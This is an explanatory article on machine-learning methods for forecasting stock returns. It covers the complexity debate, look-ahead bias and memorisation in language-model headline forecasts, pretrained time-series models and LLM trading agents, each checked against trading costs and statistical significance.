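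A long-short portfolio earns more from small stocks even though the three-layer network had a lower R² for them: 0.45% for the 1,000 smallest stocks, compared with 0.70% for the 1,000 largest. Gu and colleagues took the strong results for large stocks as reassurance that their models did not depend on illiquid ones. But R² measures the predictable part of returns relative to the noise, and small stocks are much noisier. If a large stock has a monthly volatility of 8%, an R² of 0.70% means that its predictable return typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points. For a small stock with a volatility of 20%, an R² of 0.45% means about 1.3 points.

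In a preliminary May 2026 paper, *All Sizzle, No Steak!*, Janisch, Dreyer, Mehraliyev and Sund retested elastic nets and neural networks on alternative samples and extended the data of earlier studies to 2023. According to the summary in CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction*, the gains from these methods weakened in recent years, especially after 2020, and came mainly from small, illiquid stocks. Company characteristics provided most of the predictive power, and economic variables added little. These results exclude trading costs, which are highest for the stocks where the gains were largest.

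Three years of data after 2020 are too few to show that the method has stopped working. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from 36 months has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 could easily produce an estimate close to zero. The weakening is more convincing because it also appears in other work, such as the tests by Gu and colleagues, in which the short positions earned almost nothing after 2000.

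*When Price Charts Rhyme*, a paper from November 2026, reports a similar decline from a much higher starting point. Its model forecasts a stock's return by finding similar price charts from the past. The model's equal-weighted Sharpe ratio was 8.49 from 2001 to 2009, 7.91 from 2010 to 2017 and 4.41 from 2018 to 2025. If returns followed a normal distribution, a strategy with a ratio of 8.49 would lose money in only about one month in 140. Even 4.41 is far above what Gu and colleagues found, and equal weighting again gives small stocks a large role. Investors probably could not have earned such returns with a meaningful amount of money.

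The researchers trained that model on data from before 2001 and then left it unchanged, so part of the decline may be due to its age. A version trained on data from 1993 to 2007 had a Sharpe ratio of 6.79 from 2010 to 2025, compared with 5.51 for the original.

### Complex models need old data

Retraining a model only on recent data leaves it more exposed to noise because the history is short. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's error into three parts: error from patterns the model is too simple to represent, error from estimating it on limited data, and error from training it on a market that has since changed. A more complex model reduces the first part but increases the second. Offsetting that increase requires a longer history, which increases the third part.

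They illustrate this with a relation that is mostly a straight line plus a small wave, where the slope of the line changes a little each period. With the unknown constants set to 1, the errors are roughly

simple model: m + 1/k + η·k

complex model: 1/k^(2/3) + η·k

where k is the number of past periods used for training, η is how much the market changes each period, and m is the error from ignoring the wave. Suppose m is 0.01. If η is 0.0001, the simple model does best with 100 periods of data and has an error of 0.030. The complex model needs about 197 periods and still has an error of 0.049. If the market changes a hundred times more slowly, the complex model can use about 3,100 periods and its error falls to 0.008, against 0.012 for the simple model. So neither model is better in general, and the best length of history depends on the model.

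Capponi and colleagues tested the idea on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, with 129 predictors. During each of the three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on all past data in more than half of the industries. They then designed a procedure that chooses both the model and the training window each month. It compares candidates in pairs on data kept out of training, and decides for each pair how far back the comparison goes. Its R² was 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the best method with a fixed comparison period. Its Sharpe ratio, which they describe as monthly, was 0.33, compared with 0.30.

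The gain was largest in the 1990 recession, when the procedure had an R² of 0.027 and the method that used all past data for its comparisons had −0.031. In the 2008 crisis the two were almost equal, at 0.041 and 0.039. A long crisis gives any method time to learn from it, and a long history may include a similar earlier crisis.

These scores are suspiciously high. An R² of 0.049 is 4.9%, about the level that Campbell and Thompson considered too profitable to believe for monthly returns. The Sharpe ratio of 0.33 is even stranger. Capponi and colleagues calculate it from the daily returns within each month, so it is a daily figure, equivalent to an annual ratio of more than 5. Even the worst method in the comparison, whose R² was negative, had a ratio equivalent to about 3.7 a year.

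Look-ahead bias could be the reason. Some of the predictors are monthly portfolio returns, and the researchers assign each month's values to every trading day in that month. Unless they used the previous month's values, a forecast for the 3rd of the month would use returns up to the 31st. A single day accounts for about 1/21, or 4.8%, of the variation in a month's return, so this error alone could produce an R² close to the reported one. Such an error would cast doubt on the size of the gain, but not on the argument about complexity and changing markets, which does not depend on these data.

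Other evidence on how much past data to use is mixed. The price-chart model improved with newer training data, but Li and colleagues found that their strategies did slightly worse when they dropped old data than when they kept all of it. The trees may have needed all the available years because they used 18,113 signals.

### A linear model for the Dow Jones index

With so little data, a simple model should have a better chance on a single index. Ho and Lin (2026), in *Machine Learning May not Outperform ARMAX in Forecasting Stock Returns*, compared machine learning with a linear model on monthly returns of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from March 1959 to December 2024, which is only 790 observations. In its simplest form, an ARMAX model is

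forecast = c + φ·(last return) + θ·(last forecast error) + β·(economic variable)

The best machine learning model did not beat the best ARMAX model. The average forecast of all the ARMAX models was more accurate than that of all the machine learning models. Ho and Lin suggest that ARMAX deals better with the correlation between one month's return and the next. Its error term may help, because it lets the model adjust the next forecast if the last one was too low. A machine learning model that receives only past returns would have to work out its own earlier errors.

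This result has little bearing on picking stocks, because a long-short portfolio does not require a forecast of the market's direction. It does show how a learned model performs when it trains only on an index's own history. Gu and colleagues instead forecast the S&P 500 by adding up their forecasts for individual stocks. Their three-layer network had a monthly R² of 1.80% for the index, compared with −0.22% for the three-characteristic regression. The network had learned from thousands of stocks a month, which may explain why it did better than the models trained on the Dow alone.

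### Reward for risk or mispricing?

If some of the gain from picking stocks is real, it has two main explanations. Stocks with high forecasts may be riskier, so investors hold them only if they earn a higher return on average. This reward for risk can last indefinitely, but it comes with heavy losses at bad times. Or investors may have made mistakes, and the forecasts help traders buy underpriced stocks and short overpriced ones. Profit from this mispricing should shrink as more traders discover it.

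Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate forecast does not show which explanation is right. To check whether known sources of return explained the profit, they compared their portfolios with six standard factors, including the market, company size and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). The factors did not explain 1.76 percentage points of the 2.26% monthly return on the four-layer network's value-weighted portfolio. The profit therefore did not come simply from repackaging these factors, but the unexplained part could be mispricing or a reward for some risk that the factors don't measure.

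The timing of profits should be more informative. If the strategy earns a reward for risk, it should do badly in recessions or market crashes, when losses hurt investors most. If it exploits pricing mistakes, it should earn more after periods of unusual optimism or pessimism. Li and colleagues tested both predictions and found little evidence that profits varied systematically with the business cycle, market volatility or investor sentiment.

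The concentration in small, illiquid stocks fits both explanations too. Traders may leave pricing mistakes uncorrected where trading is expensive, and investors may demand a higher return for holding shares they can't sell quickly.

The best evidence comes from what happens to a signal's returns after it becomes public. If the returns are a reward for bearing a risk, they should largely survive, because publishing a paper about the risk does not remove it. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the field, reports that McLean and Pontiff (2016) found lower returns after the end of the data in the original studies, and lower still after publication. The first drop suggests that the original researchers had overfitted their data, since few traders knew about the signals yet. The further drop is what one would expect if traders read the papers and corrected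 the mispricing.

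## Do models with more parameters than data forecast the market?

Forecasters normally choose a small model because they have only one market return a month to learn from. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued for a large one. They fitted up to 12,000 parameters to 12 months of US stock returns and reported a profitable market-timing strategy, which varies how much of the market it holds each month. Lee (2025), in the Bloomberg article *AQR's "Hard to Believe" Study Spurs Clash*, reported that at least six papers had challenged the study by August 2025. Kelly is head of machine learning at AQR, a fund manager that has raised money for machine-learning strategies.

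### Why a larger model can overfit less

An ordinary regression forecasts worst when it has about as many parameters as observations. Suppose a forecaster has two predictors and two months of data. In the first month both predictors equal 1 and the return is 2%. In the second they equal 1 and 1.1, and the return is −1%. The only coefficients that fit both months exactly are 32 and −30. If the first predictor stays at 1, the forecast is −4% when the second is 1.2 and 5% when it is 0.9. The coefficients are this large because the predictors hardly changed between the two months, yet the regression had to fit a difference in returns that was probably mostly noise.

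If the forecaster adds a third predictor, equal to 1 in the first month and −1 in the second, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit both months. The forecaster can pick the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the smallest-norm fit, which has coefficients of about 0.28, 0.21 and 1.51. The larger model also fits the past perfectly, but a change of 0.1 in the second predictor now moves the forecast by 0.02 percentage points instead of 3. Researchers call this fit "ridgeless" because it is what ridge regression gives as its penalty approaches zero.

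The same thing happens on a larger scale. In the simplest theoretical case, the predictors are uncorrelated and contain no information about returns. With P parameters and T months, where P is larger than T, the ridgeless fit adds an error of

σ² / (P/T − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in returns. With 12 months of data, this error is four times the noise variance for 15 parameters, equal to it for 24, and a thousandth of it for 12,000. The error shrinks even though there is nothing to learn, so a large model can beat a medium-sized one without having found any pattern.

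Kelly and colleagues add a reason why size might also help a model find patterns. Nobody knows the true relation between predictors and returns, and a model with more parameters can approximate it more closely. They prove that, once P exceeds T, this benefit outweighs the drawback of having to estimate more parameters, so expected accuracy and trading performance keep rising with size. They conclude that an analyst should always use "the largest approximating model that she can compute", preferably with a penalty. The proof assumes that the predictors contain information about returns, spread evenly across a very large number of variables.

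### Twelve thousand variables from fifteen predictors

To test this, the researchers needed a model that could grow without new data. They started with 14 standard predictors, such as the dividend yield, inflation and interest rates, and the market's latest monthly return. They then turned these into random Fourier features. For each pair of features, a computer draws 15 random weights ω, multiplies them by the predictors G, adds up the results and calculates

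sin(γ·ω′G) and cos(γ·ω′G)

where γ, set to 2, controls how strongly the features react to a change in the predictors. With just two predictors, worth 0.5 and −1.0, and random weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.1 and the features are sin(0.2) = 0.199 and cos(0.2) = 0.980. Another draw gives another pair. The random weights never change, and the regression fits only the coefficients on the features. This is equivalent to a neural network with a random first layer.

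Each month, the program fitted a ridge regression to the latest 12 months of data and set its position in the market equal to the forecast for the next month. The researchers repeated this for models with 1 to 12,000 features on data from 1926 to 2020. As the theory predicted, the strategy's volatility rose sharply to a peak at around 12 features and then fell, while its Sharpe ratio rose with model size. The largest models almost never bet against the market, and they reduced their holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

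### A negative R² with a positive Sharpe ratio

Most of these profitable models had an out-of-sample R² well below zero. Measured against a forecast of zero,

R² = [2 · average(forecast × return) − average(forecast²)] / average(return²)

The first average is the average profit from using the forecast as a position. The second grows with the size of the forecasts, whether or not they are right. Suppose the market's expected return is +0.5% in half of all months and −0.5% in the other half, and random shocks have a volatility of 5%. A perfect forecast of the expected return has an R² of 1.0%. A forecast that always gets the direction right but predicts 2.5% instead of 0.5% has an R² of −15%. Trading on either forecast gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.35, because the second leads to the same bets at five times the size. An investor using the second forecast could correct the size by cutting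 every position to a fifth.

A forecast can be useful even if its R² is negative, but a positive Sharpe ratio doesn't prove timing skill, because anyone who holds stocks usually earns one. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the market's average return equals the risk-free rate, which is not true of real stock markets.

The paper reports an annual Sharpe ratio roughly 0.47 higher than that of holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. In slides from 2022, Kelly and colleagues describe the ratio as nearly doubling. Both claims look overstated. The information ratio is the part of the return that market exposure does not explain, divided by the volatility of that part. A t-statistic of 3 over 90 years implies an information ratio of only about 0.3. The 0.47 is probably the strategy's own Sharpe ratio rather than an improvement over the market. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting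 in Equity Return Prediction*, by Guo, Huang, Li and Yu, reproduces the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.46, against 0.51 for holding the market. An investor who combined the strategy and the market in the best proportions, chosen with hindsight, would have reached a Sharpe ratio of about 0.59.

### Nagel: a momentum strategy in disguise

An information ratio of 0.3 from 12 months of training data would still be remarkable. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) reproduced the figure exactly and then investigated its source.

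The argument starts from the fact that any ridgeless regression with more parameters than observations produces a forecast that is a weighted sum of the returns in its training data. If the training window is three months long, with returns of 2%, −1% and 3% from oldest to newest, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the forecast is 0.4 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.6%.

The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each past month resemble today's. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is approximately

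exp(−γ²·d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two sets of original predictors. With γ = 2, a past month at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.61, and one at a distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.14. The regression then adjusts for how much the past months resemble one another. The 12,000 features therefore do little more than compare 15 numbers across months. Nagel calculated the forecasts directly from such comparisons, with a small adjustment for the way the original study rescaled the features, and they had a correlation of 0.93 with the original forecasts.

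The program averages the returns that followed past months when dividend yields and interest rates were like today's. With a century of data, this would be a sensible way to forecast, because it could use similar months from long ago, perhaps from the 1950s. In a 12-month window, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because most of the predictors move slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy.

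The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, because past months then resemble the current one less. If turbulence halves the weights in the example to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25, the forecast falls to 0.8% and the position shrinks with it. This is a simpler explanation for the reduced holdings before recessions, since the predictors often become more volatile then.

The returns have no influence on the weights. The program would follow momentum whether or not momentum had ever made money. Nagel tested this by adding simulated noise to the market's returns, so that good months tended to be followed by bad ones. A model that learned from its data should have reversed its bets or stopped betting. Instead it kept following momentum, and its information ratio fell from 0.26 to −0.19, although that loss was not quite statistically significant. (The 0.26 is slightly below the original figure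 because Nagel did not divide returns by their past volatility, which can create a little false predictability.)

In another test, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This destroyed most of the information the predictors could contain about returns, but kept their slow movement and changing volatility. The complex strategy still had an information ratio of 0.23. A simple rule that gives linearly declining weights to the past 12 months' returns, and divides by the predictors' variance, had a ratio of 0.39. After accounting for that rule as well as the market, the complex strategy's ratio fell to 0.10 and was no longer significant.

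The complex strategy's information ratio dropped to about 0.16 when it was trained on 60 or 120 months of data instead of 12. This also suggests that the model was not learning, because more data should help a model that learns, unless the market changes so fast that older data make its forecasts worse.

Nagel also calculated how much any such model could learn from 12 months of data. If returns depended on 12,000 uncorrelated variables of similar importance, 12 observations would provide information about only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which those variables can move. With the amount of noise that Kelly and colleagues assumed in their own examples, the strategy could reach an annual Sharpe ratio of only 0.017, and even with no noise, only about 0.10. This calculation is less decisive than the tests, because the real features all come from 15 predictors and are highly correlated. A pattern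 along a few main directions would be easier to learn, but it would also be simple enough that a much smaller model might find it.

### The missing constant

In *Simplified* (2025), Buncic objects to how Kelly and colleagues compared small and large models. As LeCompte notes in *Complexity, or Simplicity?*, Buncic used the same data and prediction models as the original study. One objection is to how the study averaged its results. Because the features are random, Kelly and colleagues ran each model size many times with new random weights, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each run and averaged the ratios. Buncic averaged the forecasts and then calculated one ratio.

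The order of averaging matters more for small models. Suppose four small models each have a Sharpe ratio of 0.1, and their returns are equally volatile and uncorrelated. The average of their ratios is 0.1, but an investor who averaged their forecasts would have a ratio of 0.2. Large models gain almost nothing from averaging forecasts, because different random draws give them nearly identical forecasts. According to Nagel, the advantage of larger models disappeared when Buncic averaged the forecasts first. Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the critics' challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. On averaging, they argued that an average of many small models is in effect one large model. That is reasonable, since a thousand two-feature models together use 2,000 features. But it also means an investor can get the benefit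 of a large model without fitting a single huge regression.

Buncic's other objection is that the regressions have no constant term. A regression normally includes one so that it forecasts the average return if the predictors turn out to be useless. Kelly and Malamud defended leaving it out on the grounds that the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. However, the regressions used returns divided by their recent volatility, and Guo and colleagues found that these scaled returns averaged 0.16, which is significantly above zero. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of slides from Seoul National University, Kelly and Malamud also wanted to stop the model from simply following momentum. With a 12-month window, a constant would indeed build the past year's average return into the forecast.

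Guo and colleagues showed that the model recovers that average anyway. Because slow predictors hardly change over 12 months, many of the features are almost constant and can replace the missing term. Subtracting each feature's 12-month average prevents this. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios for models with 12,000 features and the penalty that worked best in the original study.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
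|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Position equal to the past 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Complex model without a constant, as in the original | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Complex model with a constant | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Complex model without a constant, averages removed from features | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With a constant, the complex model was almost the same strategy as the 12-month average, and their returns had a correlation of 0.97. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, found a correlation of 0.975 between that average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised model. Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with blocks from randomly chosen periods, and the Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real predictors when past data determined the penalty.

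The past average explains less of the original version, which has no constant. The correlation was only 0.50, and the strategy's remaining profit had a t-statistic of 1.81, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nagel's momentum rule with volatility timing explains more. Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel designed this rule after seeing their results, so it was not an existing strategy that an investor would have used. This objection matters less here than it would in a comparison of trading strategies, because the rule is meant to explain what the model does, and Nagel derived its form from the regression itself.

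### Theorem, result and advice

None of these critics found an error in the theorem, and Nagel accepts that a large model with suitable shrinkage can outperform a small one that leaves out relevant predictors. But the theorem only compares large models with smaller ones. It does not show that either beats the historical average, or that predictors of the stock market contain enough information for the gain to matter. In the theory, the best penalty is P/T divided by the strength of the true signal. As the signal approaches zero, this penalty grows without limit, and the forecast of a model with a constant approaches the average return.

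The empirical result is reproducible, but it is not good evidence that complex models learn from very short histories. The strongest reason for doubt comes from Nagel's tests, in which the strategy kept making the same bets after the pattern in returns had been reversed. Nagel also found that almost all the gains came before or during the 1970s, and since 1975 the complex strategy has had a lower Sharpe ratio than the market.

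The advice to use the largest possible model has the least support. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reports that in the original study, going beyond 50 features per month of data brought no further gains, so 600 features would have done about as well as 12,000. The number of features is also a poor measure of complexity, because a penalty can make most of them irrelevant. Guo and colleagues measured complexity with effective degrees of freedom, which count how many parameters a penalised model can really adjust. When past data determined the penalty, the model with 12,000 features had a median of 2.49, including the constant.

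The penalty probably matters more than the model's size. *Is sophistication a panacea?* cites a 2025 result by Shen and Xiu that, when signals are weak, a ridge regression with many predictors beats a forecast of zero only if the penalty is substantial. Kelly compares large forecasting models with language models, which also improved as they grew, but language models train on enormous amounts of text, while each of these regressions was fitted to 12 returns. The stock-picking networks of Gu and colleagues are a more promising case for complexity because they had far more data.

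## Can language models and pretrained time-series models forecast returns?

Researchers can work around the shortage of return data by training a model mostly on other data. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, and an investor can ask it what a piece of news means for a share price. A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of numerical series and then forecasts new ones. Both kinds of pretrained model are hard to test on past data because their training data may include the test period.

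### From a headline to a forecast

A program sends the language model a headline and asks whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. It records the answer as +1, −1 or 0. The researcher then fits a regression:

next-day return = company constant + date constant + β · label

The date constant removes the market's movement on that day, and the company constant removes the stock's usual return. If β is 0.21, a stock with a good headline earns on average 0.21 percentage points more the next day than one with a neutral headline.

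In 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang used ChatGPT to label headlines, and the labels predicted returns. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) explains that the headlines came from after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Other researchers were less strict. In 2024, Jha and colleagues used transcripts of earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 to predict companies' investment spending, and the model's training text very probably covered those years.

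### When the model already knows the answer

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a cutoff of December 2023, whether Kodak's shares went up or down on 29 July 2020. Without seeing a headline, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". If it is shown the Kodak headline in a backtest and answers "good", we can't tell whether it interpreted the news or remembered the outcome. Splitting the test data by date doesn't remove this look-ahead bias, because the later information is already in the model's parameters.

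Newer models have the same problem. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, again without any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not significantly different from zero.

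The cleanest remedy is to test only on news from after the cutoff, but that leaves little data for testing a recent model. Hiding company names and dates is easier, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither masking nor telling the model to ignore later knowledge prevented recall.

Gao and colleagues instead developed a statistical test for memorisation. For each of 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, they asked Llama the Kodak question about the company in the headline and the next trading day, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. The recall score is the total probability Llama gave to "up" and "down". About 23% of cases scored above 0.95, and 42% scored almost zero. In 2024, after the cutoff, every score was practically zero.

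The answers to this question predicted returns on their own, which is strong evidence of memory. The headline labels also predicted returns better where recall was high. The next-day return was 0.14 points higher for a good label than for a neutral one when the recall score was zero, and 0.30 points higher when it was one. The average effect was 0.21 points, so memory might account for about a third of it.

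That share could be too high. Heavily reported events are easier to remember and probably move prices more, so the labels might predict returns better for them even without memory. The 2024 data can't be used to test this, because recall hardly varied that year. They do show that labels can predict returns without memory, since the effect was 0.44 points, about twice as large as in the earlier years.

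Another approach tries to suppress later knowledge while the model is answering. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust a large model's output with two small ones, one trained on the text to forget and the other on the text to keep:

new probability ∝ large model's probability × (keep model's probability / forget model's probability)^α

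Suppose the large model gives "up" 80% and "down" 20%, and the forget model gives the same probabilities because its training data also included the outcome. If the keep model gives 50% to each and α is 1, the corrected probabilities are 50% each. With this method, a Google model recalled far fewer past company takeovers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. But the correction can become noise if the small models expect a different answer format.

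### DatedGPT: models that stop at a fixed year

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on old text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Newer models, or people who know about later events, usually write the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, so Yan and colleagues built theirs from each year's own documents, using only words from the document and a fixed list of connecting words.

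The 2013 model labelled the headlines of 2014, the 2014 model those of 2015, and so on, for 61,290 headlines up to 2024. Yan and colleagues also labelled the headlines from all the years with the 2024 model, to see how much look-ahead bias would add to the results. They also tested PIT, a similar family of date-limited models with 4 billion parameters, and several ordinary models. The table shows how much the next-day return rises, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), when the label rises by one standard deviation. The Sharpe ratios are for a portfolio that buys stocks with good headlines and shorts those with bad ones, before trading costs.

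| Model | Return per standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, previous year's model | 28.3 | 3.20 |
| DatedGPT, 2024 model for all years | 33.0 | 3.65 |
| PIT, previous year's model | 29.6 | 3.37 |
| PIT, 2024 model for all years | 32.7 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.5 | 3.75 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 26.1 | 3.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.3 | 4.01 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 13.4 | 1.63 |

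Look-ahead bias added 4.7 basis points for DatedGPT and 3.1 for PIT, so most of the predictive power remained without it. Model quality mattered more than the bias. DatedGPT scored only 4.9 before it was trained to follow instructions, and ChronoGPT, another date-limited family, scored 5.8 even after that training.

Yan and colleagues emphasise a much larger figure for the bias, 26.4 basis points. That figure is per standard deviation of the difference between the two models' labels, so it can't be subtracted from the 33.0. The test behind it also doesn't isolate the effect of memory. If two people who knew nothing about the future labelled the same headlines, adding the second person's labels would probably improve the forecast too, because some of their mistakes would cancel out.

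The 4.7 points are a fairer estimate for a small model, but an uncertain one, because each of the two results has a standard error of more than 2. The test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama suggested that memory accounts for a bigger share of forecasting ability, possibly because a larger model can memorise more. In both studies, a substantial part of that ability does not depend on memory.

### What an investor could keep

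DatedGPT's portfolio earned 0.73% a day before trading costs. Headlines change daily, so suppose the investor replaces every position each day. For every $100 on each side, the investor buys and sells $100 of stocks with good news, and shorts and buys back $100 of stocks with bad news. A cost of about 18 basis points on each of these four trades would eliminate the profit.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, use earlier cost estimates of about 11 basis points for large US stocks and 21 for small ones. After these costs, the portfolio would earn about 0.28% a day at 11 basis points, with a Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.2, but lose about 0.12% a day at 21, even before fees for borrowing shares.

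The timing of the headlines could matter even more. Suppose a company reports good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, and its shares open 4% higher the next morning. A test that matches headlines and prices by date counts the 4% as profit, but nobody could have bought at the 16:00 price after reading the news. Wang measured this error on 2026 data with a simple rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and shorted it after bad news. With headlines and prices matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When it used each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 6.7. The difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which appeared to earn 103.0 basis points per trade but actually lost 8.3.

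Yan and colleagues don't say how they treated headlines published after the close. If they counted them on the day of publication, investors couldn't have earned some of the 28.3 basis points. Gao and colleagues moved such headlines to the next day and still found that the labels predicted returns, so timing can't explain the whole effect. Company size may also matter. Wang used 56 large US companies and found no measurable price movement left to exploit an hour after a headline appeared. Gao and colleagues covered 1,587 companies, and prices of the smaller ones may react more slowly.

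### Foundation models for numerical series

Amazon's Chronos treats a series of numbers much like a sentence. It divides each value by the average size of the recent values and assigns the result to one of many narrow ranges, which serve as words. For returns of 1.0%, −2.0%, 0.6% and −0.4%, the average size is 1.0%, so the scaled values are 1.0, −2.0, 0.6 and −0.4. The model then gives a probability for each range on the next day, and the forecast is the average of several random draws from these probabilities. Google's TimesFM takes blocks of consecutive values as input and produces a number directly.

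If patterns in other series carried over to stock returns, an investor could use a pretrained time-series model without collecting decades of financial data. Rahimikia and colleagues compared three versions of these models: off the shelf, fine-tuned (trained further on financial returns), and trained from scratch on financial returns alone. The models forecast next-day returns for US stocks from 2001 to 2023, using only each stock's own past returns. The benchmark was CatBoost, a form of boosted trees. The table shows results with 512 days of past returns as input. Forecasts are measured against a forecast of zero, and results for the portfolios, which trade daily, are before costs.

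| Model | R² | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | −0.03% | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, off the shelf | −1.37% | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, trained on US returns | −0.59% | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM, off the shelf | −2.80% | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | −0.73 | −0.07 |
| TimesFM, trained on US returns | −14.75% | 3.61 | 0.51 |

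Training from scratch on returns worked much better than either use of the public models, even though the Chronos version trained this way had about 46 million parameters, compared with 710 million in the public one. The general patterns learned in pretraining may even have made forecasts worse. With only five days of returns as input, off-the-shelf Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it predicted recent movements would continue, whereas daily stock returns tend to reverse.

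The evidence against fine-tuning is weaker, because Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings unchanged. TimesFM's R² of −147% means that its squared errors were about two and a half times those of a forecast of zero, so those settings evidently did not suit daily returns. More careful fine-tuning might do better.

More varied training data did help TimesFM. Its equal-weighted Sharpe ratio rose to 7.62 when Rahimikia and colleagues trained it on returns from 94 countries and regions together with company characteristics, and it reached 7.07 when they replaced the characteristics with artificial series unrelated to finance. The variety of the added data therefore seems to have mattered more than its financial content.

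These high ratios come mainly from small stocks. For boosted trees, the ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest. Trading costs also removed most of the profit. With a daily charge of about 11 basis points on each large stock and 21 on each small one, the ratio for boosted trees fell from 6.39 to 0.16, and the ratio for Chronos trained on US returns fell from 5.42 to −1.34. TimesFM with the artificial series had the highest ratio after costs, at 0.71. The charge is too high when the investor keeps a stock from one day to the next, but too low when the investor sells it and buys another.

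Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, report results more favourable to off-the-shelf models. They compared six of them with five neural networks trained separately on each stock, forecasting the returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 trading days ahead. Pretrained models did best in eight of ten tasks, but each stock counts twice, once for ordinary and once for logarithmic returns, which are almost the same for daily data. Only two of the reported cases were significantly better than a forecast of zero, even without correcting for the number of tests.

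Even the ranking is doubtful, because the models were apparently not all tested on the same days. The errors and scores reported for Apple imply that a forecast of zero had an average error of 1.01% in the comparison with TimesFM and 1.21% in the comparison with Chronos, when the two figures should be the same. TimesFM may have won because its days were calmer. One of the two significant results is also implausibly good. For Google, a model called Moirai had an average error 23% below that of a forecast of zero, which would correspond to an R² of about 40% if returns were normally distributed.

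### Letting the models trade

A trading agent is a program that regularly gives a language model prices and news, asks it what to buy and sell, and carries out the orders. In live tests, the model can't have seen the outcome. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* describes a live test, starting on 19 November 2025, in which each agent had $10,000 in simulated money and could trade US stocks and funds every hour. But nobody can rerun a live test to check for luck or add a later model, because each trading day happens only once. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that the same model can trade very differently from one run to the next, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable.

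The largest live record comes from cryptocurrency markets. T.J. (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two groups of agents over about six months. The first group was 3,505 accounts that traded users' money for 21 days. The second had 91 to 117 agents active at a time, trading futures from June to August 2026. The second group was unprofitable and did worse than a matched group of ordinary traders. In T.J.'s data, 43% of positions gained at least 3% within the first 24 hours, but about half of those still ended in a loss. A brief 3% gain is weak evidence of skill in such volatile markets, but the agents were clearly poor at deciding when to sell.

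Wang's backtest is better able to separate skill from luck because it can repeat the same period. It covers 91 runs of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each agent could hold up to ten of 56 large stocks, made decisions every five trading days, and saw only headlines published before the close. Orders were filled at the next opening price and incurred trading costs. An S&P 500 fund would have returned 12.1% from January to 11 November 2026, −18.6% in 2022 and 17.2% in 2020.

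The index alone is not a sufficient benchmark here, because Wang chose the 56 stocks from companies that are large today. An equal investment in all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, so an agent picking from the list at random could easily have beaten the index. Wang therefore calculated how much of each return came from exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. The rest, known as alpha, was not statistically significant in any run.

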